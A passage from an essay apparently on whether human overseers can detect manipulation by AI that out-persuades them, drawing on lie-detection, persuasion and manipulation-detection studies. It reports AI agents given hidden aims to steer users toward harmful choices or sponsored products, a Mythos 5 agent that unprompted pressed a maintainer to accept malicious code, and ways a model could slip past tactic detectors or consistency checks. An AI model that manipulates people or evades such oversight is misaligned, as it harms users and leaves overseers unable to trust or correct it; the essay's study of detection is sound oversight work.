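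This appears to contradict the DeceIT results, but Littrell and colleagues measured how often people bullshit, not how well, and someone who does it constantly may still convince nobody. *My Mum was a cop…* (Kenrick, 2023) found in four studies that expert liars had practised in a focused and strategic way, and that a lot of practice was not enough by itself. Liars also get almost no feedback in everyday life, since people who see through a lie often do not mention it. The bullshitting studies are therefore evidence against a looser version of the equal-skill claim, that anyone who spends a lot of time misleading people learns to recognise when others do it, but they do not show that skilled persuaders are easy to fool.

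The distinction matters if a hospital is choosing someone to review its model's transcripts. A salesman with thirty years of experience has practiced persuasion, but neither his experience nor his confidence shows that he is good at detecting it. In research on lie detection, age and occupation have not consistently predicted accuracy. The hospital would do better to test candidates on transcripts already known to contain manipulation or not, and see who judges them correctly.

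### Checking facts and asking better questions

The lies in DeceIT concern the speaker's own opinions, such as whether they support a smoking ban, so judges cannot check them against evidence. Checking is the most useful substitute for skill at spotting lies. Without it, the game is a good test of reading people but a poor guide to what an overseer can do with records and time. The nurse, for example, can look up the recovery time that the model gave the patient. The model's reason for choosing the survival figure is more like a private opinion, so the human experiments are a closer comparison for that part of her task.

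Since the natural cues are weak, Hartwig and Bond recommend making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently instead of teaching judges which cues to watch. Interrogators do this by holding back what they know, a technique called the strategic use of evidence. Suppose a detective has footage of a man in a car park on the night of a theft. If she shows it to him at once, he can invent an innocent reason for being there. If she first asks him to describe his evening, an innocent man will probably mention the car park, while the thief may leave it out and contradict the footage. She can notice that contradiction without reading his face or being able to invent a better story than his.

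Law and colleagues cite research in which disclosing evidence late increased the differences between what liars and truth-tellers said. They also cite 71% accuracy for judges who analysed the content of statements. If those judges were equally accurate on lies and truths, their d′ was about 1.1, compared with 0.2 for someone who is right 54% of the time. This is a large improvement, and the method does not require the user to lie well. But if one transcript in a hundred were manipulative, a nurse who was 71% accurate on both kinds would raise about 40 false alarms for each manipulative transcript she caught.

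The nurse could adapt the detective's method. In a new conversation that does not mention the patient, she could ask the model for the usual recovery time and any milder treatments, then compare its answers with what it told him. If it lists a treatment it never mentioned to him, she has found an omission she could not have seen from his transcript alone. She can also repeat the question in as many new conversations as she likes, whereas a human suspect would remember the first interview. But the method works only if the model is inconsistent. A model that slants its answers the same way for everyone would pass, and so might one that recognises the question as a test.

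These methods also offer the best way to test the strong form of the equal-skill claim with human subjects. Researchers could measure how well people lie, train all of them to check content or withhold evidence, and then measure how well they catch skilled liars. If the worst liars became as accurate as the best, the method would have made up for their lack of skill at lying. If they gained little, using such a method well would seem to also require some understanding of how to deceive.

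### From human liars to a more persuasive AI

The DeceIT correlations support only the weak form of the equal-skill claim. Under the strong form, judges should catch people who lie worse than they do and miss people who lie better. But the correlations could arise without this pattern. Suppose a judge's success depends on her own ability to detect lies plus how transparent the speaker is, and good liars have more of this ability. A poor liar would then be worse than a good liar at judging any given opponent, but she could still catch a transparent opponent who lied better than she did.

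The experiments' data could distinguish these possibilities. In the second experiment, 15 groups of five produced 300 judge-speaker pairings, each with 16 verdicts. Researchers could check whether accuracy falls sharply when the speaker is a better liar than the judge. The published analyses don't show this because they average each player's results over all four opponents. Sixteen verdicts are too few to say much about any one pair, but a large drop might be detectable across all 300.

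Comparable skill is not sufficient for reliable detection. The players were ordinary volunteers judging other ordinary volunteers, so on average they were well matched, but they judged only 54% and 51.5% of statements correctly in the two experiments. Based on the correlations, even a player two standard deviations better than average at lying, roughly the best one in 44, would judge only about 61% correctly in either experiment. This does not refute the strong form, that comparable skill is necessary, but a hospital should not expect to solve its problem by teaching the nurse to manipulate people as well as the model does.

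If the correlation between lying well and detecting lies held for an AI that lies better than any person, the AI should also detect lies better than people do, which might make it a useful monitor of other models. The correlation does not imply that people become worse judges when they face such an AI. They would judge it less accurately because its lies would be harder to distinguish from its truths, which depends on the AI's skill as a speaker.

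People who rely on demeanour are right about 54% of the time, only four points better than guessing. But a skilled deceiver can push their accuracy well below chance, as the recording that fooled 82% of German judges did. An AI that learned to seem honest when lying could do the same to overseers who trusted their impressions, and they would not feel any uncertainty that might warn them.

How far the human result applies to AI depends on its cause. If players did well in both roles because they knew about pauses, the link should disappear in written conversation with a model, where a delay may only reflect a busy server. Wright and colleagues also consider it possible that these players were good at working out what other people believe and expect. In that case, the link could persist in text and favour overseers with the same ability. Researchers could start to separate these explanations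 by running DeceIT through written messages that all appear after the same delay.

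## Whether people notice when a more persuasive AI is influencing them

A person who talks with an AI in writing has no facial expressions or tone of voice to judge, and current models argue better than almost anyone that person is likely to meet. Researchers have measured this gap in persuasive skill and how often people notice that a chatbot is influencing them, but mostly in separate experiments. A low rate of noticing therefore does not by itself show that people miss the influence because of the gap.

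### How much better AI persuades

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured the gap in persuasiveness between AI and people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. They measured persuasion as the average shift in agreement, in percentage points, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

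| Human persuaders | How many | Average shift | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

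The researchers then coached 43 of these debaters for eight hours. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have said. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The best human persuader, one of the coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four below the AI's average.

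The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Coaching the debaters did not eliminate the AI's lead, but when the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

### More claims than a listener can check

The number of factual claims may explain why. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. If a conversation lasted 14 minutes, the unrestricted AI made a claim every 23 seconds. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. At two minutes per claim, a listener would need 74 minutes to check the unrestricted AI's claims and 24 minutes to check the restricted AI's, so in practice listeners have to leave most claims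 unchecked.

This does not prove that the AI is more persuasive because people can't keep up with it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that each extra claim might add a little persuasion, or that a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. One result counts against the idea that the AI overwhelms people. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, but five to ten months later about 14% of the AI's effect remained (1.9 of 12.9 points), compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect (0.4 of 7.3 points).

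Still, it is encouraging for overseers that the AI's advantage disappears at human speed. A nurse who reads the transcript a week later sees the same 37 claims, but at her own pace. Checking them all is tedious, and she may need a colleague's help, but she doesn't need to be able to produce 37 claims in 14 minutes herself. The failure of coaching is also encouraging. If the AI had relied on some subtle technique, debaters who could see its instructions and suggested replies might have learned it.

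These findings concern persuasion, much of which may have been fair. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, and they did not ask anyone to detect manipulation. The closest measure was a rating of whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". It had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Software extracted and checked the claims, and its mistakes would weaken any correlation. An inaccurate claim also need not be a lie. But with a correlation this small, a listener's sense of being lied to is a very poor guide to how much of what they heard was wrong.

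The fourth experiment suggests that people are no better at reporting how someone influenced them. Participants talked with an AI or a professional canvasser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person. The researchers had told it to use one strategy, explaining what a donation achieves. Yet participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven strategies they were asked about, including emotional appeals and warnings of later regret. The AI may have strayed from its instructions, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may instead have been reporting a general sense of having been convinced.

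### Seeing the steering without the motive

In other experiments, the AI had a hidden aim. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as paying for an excessive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three AI agents. The first was neutral and tried to benefit the user. The second had the hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

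Both manipulative agents made people more likely to switch to a harmful option than the neutral agent did. In financial decisions, people switched about 60% of the time after talking with either manipulative agent. The neutral agent's rate is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results section. In emotional decisions, people switched about 42% of the time with either manipulative agent and 12.8% with the neutral one. The added tactics made no detectable difference.

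Afterwards, participants commented on the agents. Nobody asked them whether the agent had an ulterior motive, but some brought it up.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Money: mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotions: mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

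Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were largely unaware of the manipulation, since participants rated the manipulative agents about as helpful as the neutral one. But people can find an agent helpful and still know it is trying to influence them. The ratings also differed in the financial decisions, where each group had about 39 people. Roughly one person did not rate the neutral agent as helpful, compared with roughly eight for the manipulative agent given tactics.

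The unprompted remarks are more informative. They probably understate how many people were suspicious, because the researchers did not ask. But nobody in the neutral financial group voiced any suspicion, so a voiced suspicion in the other financial groups was a good sign of manipulation. The agent with tactics drew these remarks from about 11 people and the agent without tactics from about 5, although the agent with tactics was no more effective. This difference may be luck. If it is real, adding manipulative technique made the agent easier to notice.

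Far fewer people became suspicious when the subject was emotional. In those conversations, the agent with tactics used 45.8% of its replies to make the user feel good and only 1.9% to give fabricated information, so a fact-checker would have found very little to flag.

People can also notice what an AI is doing and give it an innocent explanation. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its replies. They gave 179 people ordinary writing and planning tasks to do with a chatbot that had no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One person noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and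 trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for sources. With the better of the two models used, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible than the one without advertisements.

The chatbot advertised products nearly eight times in an average conversation, and a company that advertised less often would probably be harder to catch. Some of the more experienced users did recognise the advertisements at once, and one explained that most language models don't do that. Those users could see that this chatbot was different because they knew how chatbots normally behave, whether or not they could have written the advertisements themselves.

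### Failing to suspect

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* found that most people did not suspect a chatbot of steering them towards particular books, but those who did could usually identify which books it favoured. The researchers secretly designated one book in five as sponsored. When a chatbot argued for the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 26.8% when it only listed them first. Only 22.3% of the people it tried to persuade reported any bias, but when those people named the books they thought it had favoured, they were right 80.1% of the time on average. They may have been more perceptive than the rest, or may have met a clumsier sales pitch, so the others might not have done as well if someone had alerted them.

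In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. Only 14.6% of people then reported bias, and 68.0% of the products they named were sponsored. But the chatbot hid its influence partly by pushing less hard, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of d′. About 10% of people reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally. If those reports count as false alarms, d′ is about 0.54 for open persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion. The second figure is close to the average for people judging liars face to face in the first DeceIT experiment. Some of the reports may not have been false alarms, because the neutral chatbot still listed sponsored books first and people may have noticed that.

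A lack of persuasive skill can't fully explain these failures. People were worst at identifying sponsored books when the system made no arguments and just put those books at the top, a tactic that takes no rhetorical skill to understand. They probably had no reason to ask why one book came before another.

### Missing cues and unused cues

Human liars mostly go undetected because the cues to deception are weak, as Hartwig and Bond concluded. In conversations with AI, people may not use the cues even when they are strong.

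Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into text-based groups of three to work on tasks such as ranking survival items or discussing an ethical dilemma. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents. The researchers did not warn participants of this, and asked them only at the end whether each teammate was a person or an AI. Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was 0.117, with an interval that just includes zero.

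Software given the same conversations did far better. In groups of two people and one AI, it reached an AUROC of 0.983 and picked out the AI in 95.3% of the groups, compared with a third expected from guessing. The AI agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone than the people did. The software did just as well without timing information.

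People relied on other signs, some of which were misleading. They tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but across the whole experiment the AI agents tended to reply more slowly. They took a conversational style as a sign that a teammate was human, although the AI agents scored higher on it. In the terms of the lens model, there were strong cues to which teammates were AIs, but the match between those cues and the ones people used was close to zero.

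This matters because training achieves little when the cues are weak, but a judge who overlooks strong cues might learn to spot them or use software to do it. The books experiment also had cues that people didn't use. The openly persuasive chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and it attached caveats to rival books much more often. When the chatbot hid its aim, the difference was still 29 words. A shopper reading one description at a time would probably miss this difference, but an overseer could find it by counting the words in the transcripts.

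But the comparison between people and software is uneven, because Yan and colleagues trained the software on labelled conversations with the same AI agents, whereas the participants had no labelled examples and no feedback. The software might do much worse on agents with a different style, and a developer who knew which cues it uses could instruct an agent to avoid them.

Yan and colleagues also report that detection was uniformly poor and unrelated to how much participants knew about AI (r = 0.075). This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each participant judged only two teammates, so individual scores were mostly luck and the study could have missed a group of good detectors. Participants did seem to pick up on some differences, since they rated the AI teammates slightly lower than the human ones for both humanness and trust.

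The experiment also covers only whether people can tell that they are dealing with an AI, not whether they notice manipulation. An AI teammate can give honest advice, and a model can manipulate someone who, like the nurse, knows that it is a model. That knowledge may not offer much protection. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not reduce their persuasive effect.

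### Warnings and training

If people miss an AI's influence mainly because they don't suspect it, a warning should help. In the books experiment, one group was told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. Accuracy at identifying the promoted products rose from 17.9% to 35.1% (people who noticed nothing scored zero). But 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning. That difference is not statistically significant, though the experiment can't rule out a reduction of up to about 12 points.

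Some people who knew that a book was sponsored may have bought it because they liked it. The researchers suggest that people learned about the product from the label but didn't realize that the chatbot's remarks were a sales pitch. A later part of the experiment supports the researchers' explanation. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they made this choice again after the researchers had explained everything. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, whether or not they had seen labels. If the labels had made the steering clear, the explanation should have been less of a surprise to the people who saw them.

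People also have to notice a label for it to help them. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, about half of the people whose chatbot carried an advertising notice did not see it, and only four clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot to stop advertising.

In the experiments by Smith and by Poonsiriwong and their colleagues, the warnings that made people more resistant appeared during the conversation, next to the manipulative message. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't prove that the timing made the difference. But a notice at the start is plausibly less useful than one beside a caveat about a rival book, when the reader is deciding whether to believe the caveat. Placing a notice there requires something that can recognise the manipulation as it happens.

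Advice on what to look for can also mislead people. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) recommends looking for words such as "sponsored", watching for sudden changes of tone, and asking whether the product is well known, since an obscure one is more likely to be an advertisement. The last rule would have misled the participant who trusted the mentions of Coursera and LinkedIn because the names were familiar.

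There is less evidence about training. Simchon and colleagues found that inoculation against manipulative techniques makes people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news. That skill may not carry over to conversations with a model, which can reply to a person's doubts as a news item cannot. The coached debaters would have been ideal subjects for a test of the equal-skill claim, because they spent eight hours studying a more persuasive AI, but the researchers measured only how well they could persuade. Asking them before and after the coaching to pick out transcripts in which an AI had a hidden aim would have shown whether studying persuasion helps people recognise manipulation. Comparing the best and worst persuaders on the same transcripts would test the equal-skill claim more directly.

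### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to manipulate someone who was not taking part in any experiment. It did so during a cyber-security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent, which was based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It pressed one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

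AISI credits standard good practice, human judgment and caution about AI-generated code. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which cites Reuters, reports that a student warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware. The maintainer therefore had evidence about the code itself from someone other than the agent, and didn't have to win an argument with the agent. He also had little to lose by rejecting the code, because his project would keep working as before.

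AISI's security staff discovered the agent's conduct by noticing unusual data leaving a test system, again not by reading its messages. They stopped the exercise within about an hour of the alert, but by then the agent had been active for days. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring.

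This is a single case, and it is hard to interpret. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Nobody measured whether the agent was more persuasive than the maintainer, so his refusal does not refute the claim that an overseer needs comparable skill. AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Without the student's warning, the maintainer might have approved the code.

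## Recognising manipulative tactics and predicting their effect

An overseer who reads a transcript of an AI's conversation can check it against a list of known manipulative tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false deadlines. People can recognise flattery without being good at it, so a list might make up for an overseer's lack of persuasive skill. That depends on how reliably overseers can spot the tactics, and on whether the tactics are what changes people's minds.

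### Spotting tactics in a transcript

Early detectors were poor. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 short dialogues from film scripts and had three students label each one as manipulative or not. The students agreed with each other more (kappa = 0.596) than Smith's two researchers did on chatbot replies. Film characters may manipulate each other more openly than a chatbot does, and the *MentalManip* researchers had chosen dialogues that resembled known manipulation.

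They then tested language models on the dialogues that all three students had labelled the same way. GPT-4 Turbo classified 65.7% of them correctly, or 72.4% when its prompt included a few examples. About 69% of the dialogues were manipulative, so labelling every dialogue manipulative would have been more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo without examples. GPT-4 Turbo also wrongly flagged 312 of the 899 non-manipulative dialogues (35%), and Llama-2-13B, a smaller model, flagged 879. The models tended to mistake swearing and other rudeness for manipulation.

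*Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) reports 73.9% accuracy for GPT-4o, a later model, without examples, but the paper's other scores imply that it still flagged nearly three-quarters of the harmless dialogues as manipulative. Examples combined with step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy to 77.8%.

More recently, *CogManip* (2026) compared a language model's manipulation scores with those of human annotators on 1,680 dialogues. Some annotators' scores ranged from 0 to 120, while the model's were mostly between 20 and 40, so *CogManip* put every scorer on the same scale before calculating a correlation of 0.459. This is strong evidence that the agreement isn't luck, but the model's scores account for only about 21% of the variation in the human ones. *CogManip* goes further and presents the correlation as strong evidence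 that the model is a reliable judge. Part of the unexplained variation must come from the annotators, who differed so much that even an ideal detector could not have matched them all.

### Do the tactics predict who changes their mind?

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether detectors of this kind pick out the conversations that change people's beliefs. Their taxonomy, PUPPET, separates the question of whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong. Whether it is manipulative depends on how hidden it is, whether it exploits a weakness, and whether it is tailored to the person, though it doesn't need all of these features to count. PUPPET lists 17 tactics for exploiting weaknesses. Some work on emotions, such as guilt and flattery, some on social norms, such as appeals to authority or popularity, and some on attention, such as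 defaults and framing something as a gain or a loss.

Whether manipulation is wrong depends partly on whose interests it serves. PUPPET also treats manipulation as worse when the target is vulnerable, when the decision is hard to reverse, or when one side has much more power. All three conditions could apply when a patient is deciding whether to have an operation.

The researchers then had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. The model had a hidden incentive that was harmful to the user in some conversations, a beneficial one in others, and none in the rest. Each of these three versions had a generic form and a form personalised to the participant's background and personality, which made six groups.

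Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the question about investing, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Beliefs changed by an average of 3.3 points, but the standard deviation was about 22, so some people's beliefs changed much more.

To test the detectors, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score every conversation, using prompts from four earlier projects on manipulation, persuasion and honesty. They compared these scores with how far each person's belief shifted in either direction.

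| What GPT-4o scored | Correlation with the size of the shift |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Manipulation, with a prompt designed for courtroom dialogue | 0.039 |
| Manipulation, with the *MentalManip* prompt | −0.022 |
| Truthfulness, from 1 to 5 | 0.004 |

Only the persuasiveness rating had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the shift, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The sample was large enough to give about a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, so any link between the detected tactics and the size of the shift is probably very small.

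This doesn't show that the detectors failed to recognise manipulation, because Shen and colleagues compared the detectors' scores with belief shifts, not with the model's hidden instructions. They stress that finding manipulative language is a different task from predicting its effect. A person can recognise a guilt trip without changing their belief. People also changed their beliefs for fair reasons, and some of the recorded shifts probably came from careless use of the slider. A gap in persuasive skill can't explain the result either, because GPT-4o both held the conversations and scored them.

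### Predicting the shift directly

Shen and colleagues next gave four models the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The table compares the predicted shifts with the real ones. The error is the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Error, in points | Average predicted shift (actual: 3.3) |
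|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 21.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 21.3 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 21.3 | 3.2 |

The correlations are far higher than those of the tactic detectors, but the errors are large. Predicting a shift of 3.3 points for everybody would have given an error of about 22, and GPT-4o's error was only about 9% smaller. Shen and colleagues write in their abstract that the models underestimated how far people's beliefs would move. GPT-4o did, but Gemini and Llama overestimated it. Giving the models details of the participants' backgrounds and personalities made little difference, and GPT-4o's correlation fell slightly, to 0.453. All four models are well behind the best ones of 2026, which might predict better.

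The models may have predicted the shift in ratings without recognising any persuasive technique. Their input included the participant's replies, and a reply saying that the advice makes sense suggests that the participant was persuaded. It also included the first rating, which would predict some of the shift by itself, because someone who starts at 95 has much more room to go down than up. Comparing the models' predictions with ones made from the first rating alone would show how much the transcript improved accuracy.

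Even if the nurse could perfectly predict how the patient's beliefs would change, she could not tell from the prediction whether he had changed his mind for good reasons.

### Cues, beliefs and actions in three domains

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted manipulative cues and measured their effects in nine studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100, such as which of two investment funds or food supplements they preferred. They then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side, and rated their view again.

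The model always had a covert goal, such as persuading people to favour the riskier fund. In one group, the researchers instructed it to use particular manipulative cues. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or maligning another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the target
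- casting doubt on the target's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A language model checked each reply for these cues. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, it was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed only 57.3% of the time with human labellers, who worked from written definitions and examples. When experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with the lay labellers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A list of cues is therefore enough to catch clear cases, but it doesn't get people to agree on hard ones. Nobody measured how persuasive the labellers were, so the experiment can't show whether better persuaders would have done better.

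The team counted cues only in the policy conversations, where it had validated the labelling. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Most of that 8.8% probably did contain cues, since the same labelling flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model was just helping someone decide.

To measure belief change, the researchers counted people who initially disagreed as flipped if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted people who began neutral or in agreement as strengthened if they moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale. The next table gives the share of people in the first group who flipped, calculated from the published counts.

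| Domain | AI told to use cues | AI given only the goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy conversations, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but made no detectable difference to how many people flipped. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 10 percentage points, so a modest effect remains possible. Sabour and colleagues found a similar result when they added manipulation tactics to an agent that already had a hidden aim.

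In the health conversations, by contrast, the model flipped significantly more people when it was told to use cues than when it was given only the goal. But the goal-only version was unusually dull, and participants rated it as repetitive and gave it 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, against 3.3 for the version told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have kept the model close to the information in its instructions. The manipulative instructions may have worked by making the conversation livelier rather than through the cues themselves, but this is hard to tell without a count of cues in the health conversations.

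People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of cues they tested. The causation could also be reversed, since a model might appeal to guilt because the other person is already resisting. Assigning single cues at random would show which explanation is right.

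The manipulative version of the AI changed people's stated preferences without detectably changing what they paid for. In the finance studies, about 60% of people who talked with either version staked a bonus payment on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the health studies, 10% to 11% of people who talked with the AI gave up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement, compared with 10% of those who read the cards.

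The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to act but less likely to become more convinced. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, according to DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). So an overseer can't assume that a model that failed to sway people about supplements will also fail to sway them about investments.

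### Influence that uses none of the tactics

Suppose the model's advice to the patient contains only true statements. It includes the operation's 90% survival rate and the fact that most people are back at work in six weeks. It describes two patients who did well, and mentions the milder treatment once, in the middle of an unrelated sentence. The advice does not frighten or hurry the patient or make him any false promises, and it contains none of DeepMind's eight cues.

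PUPPET's longer list of tactics covers vivid individual stories. It also includes describing an outcome as a gain or a loss, so a nurse who used it could flag the survival figure. But it has no entry for barely mentioning a treatment, as the model did. Tactic detectors label the text in front of them, while selective emphasis works largely through omission. To notice how little the model said about the treatment, the nurse needs medical knowledge more than a talent for persuasion.

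DeepMind's comparison group gives some idea of how well one-sided information works by itself. Participants who read the cards saw only points that favoured one conclusion. For instance, those whom the researchers wanted to support police use of live facial recognition read about faster arrests and finding missing children, but not about wrongful arrests and racial bias. Those cards went to participants whom the researchers wanted to oppose it. Some cards might count as appeals to fear, but most contain nothing that a reader could detect with a list of cues.

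In the health studies, the cards showed a few short, favourable reviews. Among people who were neutral or already leaned the intended way, the cards strengthened the preferences of 58%, compared with 50% for a conversation with a leading model that was given only the goal. The reviews were fictional, so the studies tested the effect of selecting favourable information, but not of selecting only true information. No group read balanced information, so it is unclear how many people's preferences would have strengthened anyway.

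A longer list of tactics would catch more slanted advice, but it would also flag more honest advice. PUPPET counts a reference to leading researchers as an appeal to authority, but fair persuaders also cite research as evidence. DeepMind avoids some of these errors by using definitions that depend on what is true. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, and urgency counts only if it is false. To apply these definitions, the nurse must know how dangerous the operation is. This again requires knowledge of the subject, and she probably has more of it than a professional negotiator.

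Persuasive skill might still help her with slants that nobody has listed. A good persuader may notice that the AI buried the milder treatment, because she would have buried it in the same place. This is a reason to expect the weak form of the equal-skill claim to hold for transcripts.

The policy results also suggest that a manipulative model may lose very little influence by avoiding cues. The version given only the goal used cues in 71% fewer replies and flipped almost as many people. If developers trained a model until a cue detector found nothing, the model might keep most of its influence.

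### Why failed attempts still count

Overseers should look at tactics as well as results. Suppose the model tells a patient that his children will never forgive him if he refuses the operation, and he laughs and refuses anyway. His beliefs have not changed, so an overseer who measured only outcomes would record nothing. But the model tried to bypass his judgment, and the same tactic may work on a patient who is more frightened or more alone. Akbulut and colleagues would class the attempt as a process harm even though it failed.

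They also argue on practical grounds that, before a model is released, developers can observe how it behaves but can't yet see its effect on millions of users. An attempt that fails in testing still shows what the model will try to do. The European Union's AI Act instead prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. King similarly describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. Under that description, tricking a man into an operation he turned out to need would not count as harmful manipulation.

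Naming tactics can protect people even if counting them predicts little about their effect. The tags that Smith and colleagues displayed made people more resistant without making them less confident in their final beliefs. But the tags also revealed that the chatbot had a plan, which may have mattered more than naming the tactics.

Counting manipulative cues is a bad way to rank models by influence. A model that appeals to guilt in every conversation would score higher than one that uses few cues but changes twice as many minds. An overseer has good reasons to object to both, but she will find the second only if she measures its effect on people.

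### Finding influence in the outcomes

Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 35 in every 100 switched after reading the cards, and the switching rate was about 27 percentage points higher among those who discussed finance with the goal-only version of Gemini. No reader could have identified this effect from a single transcript, because some of the people who switched after a conversation would also have switched after reading the cards. An overseer can detect it only by comparing the two groups' switching rates, which requires arithmetic but no skill at persuasion.

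The method depends on the comparison group. DeepMind's cards were also one-sided, so the difference measures how much more effect the AI had than slanted text, not the AI's whole effect. Akbulut and colleagues note that the cards were unusually effective in the health studies, which may partly explain why the AI looked weak there. A hospital would learn more by comparing its model with a balanced leaflet, or with the same model given no goal of its own. Either way, it should assign patients to the two groups at random.

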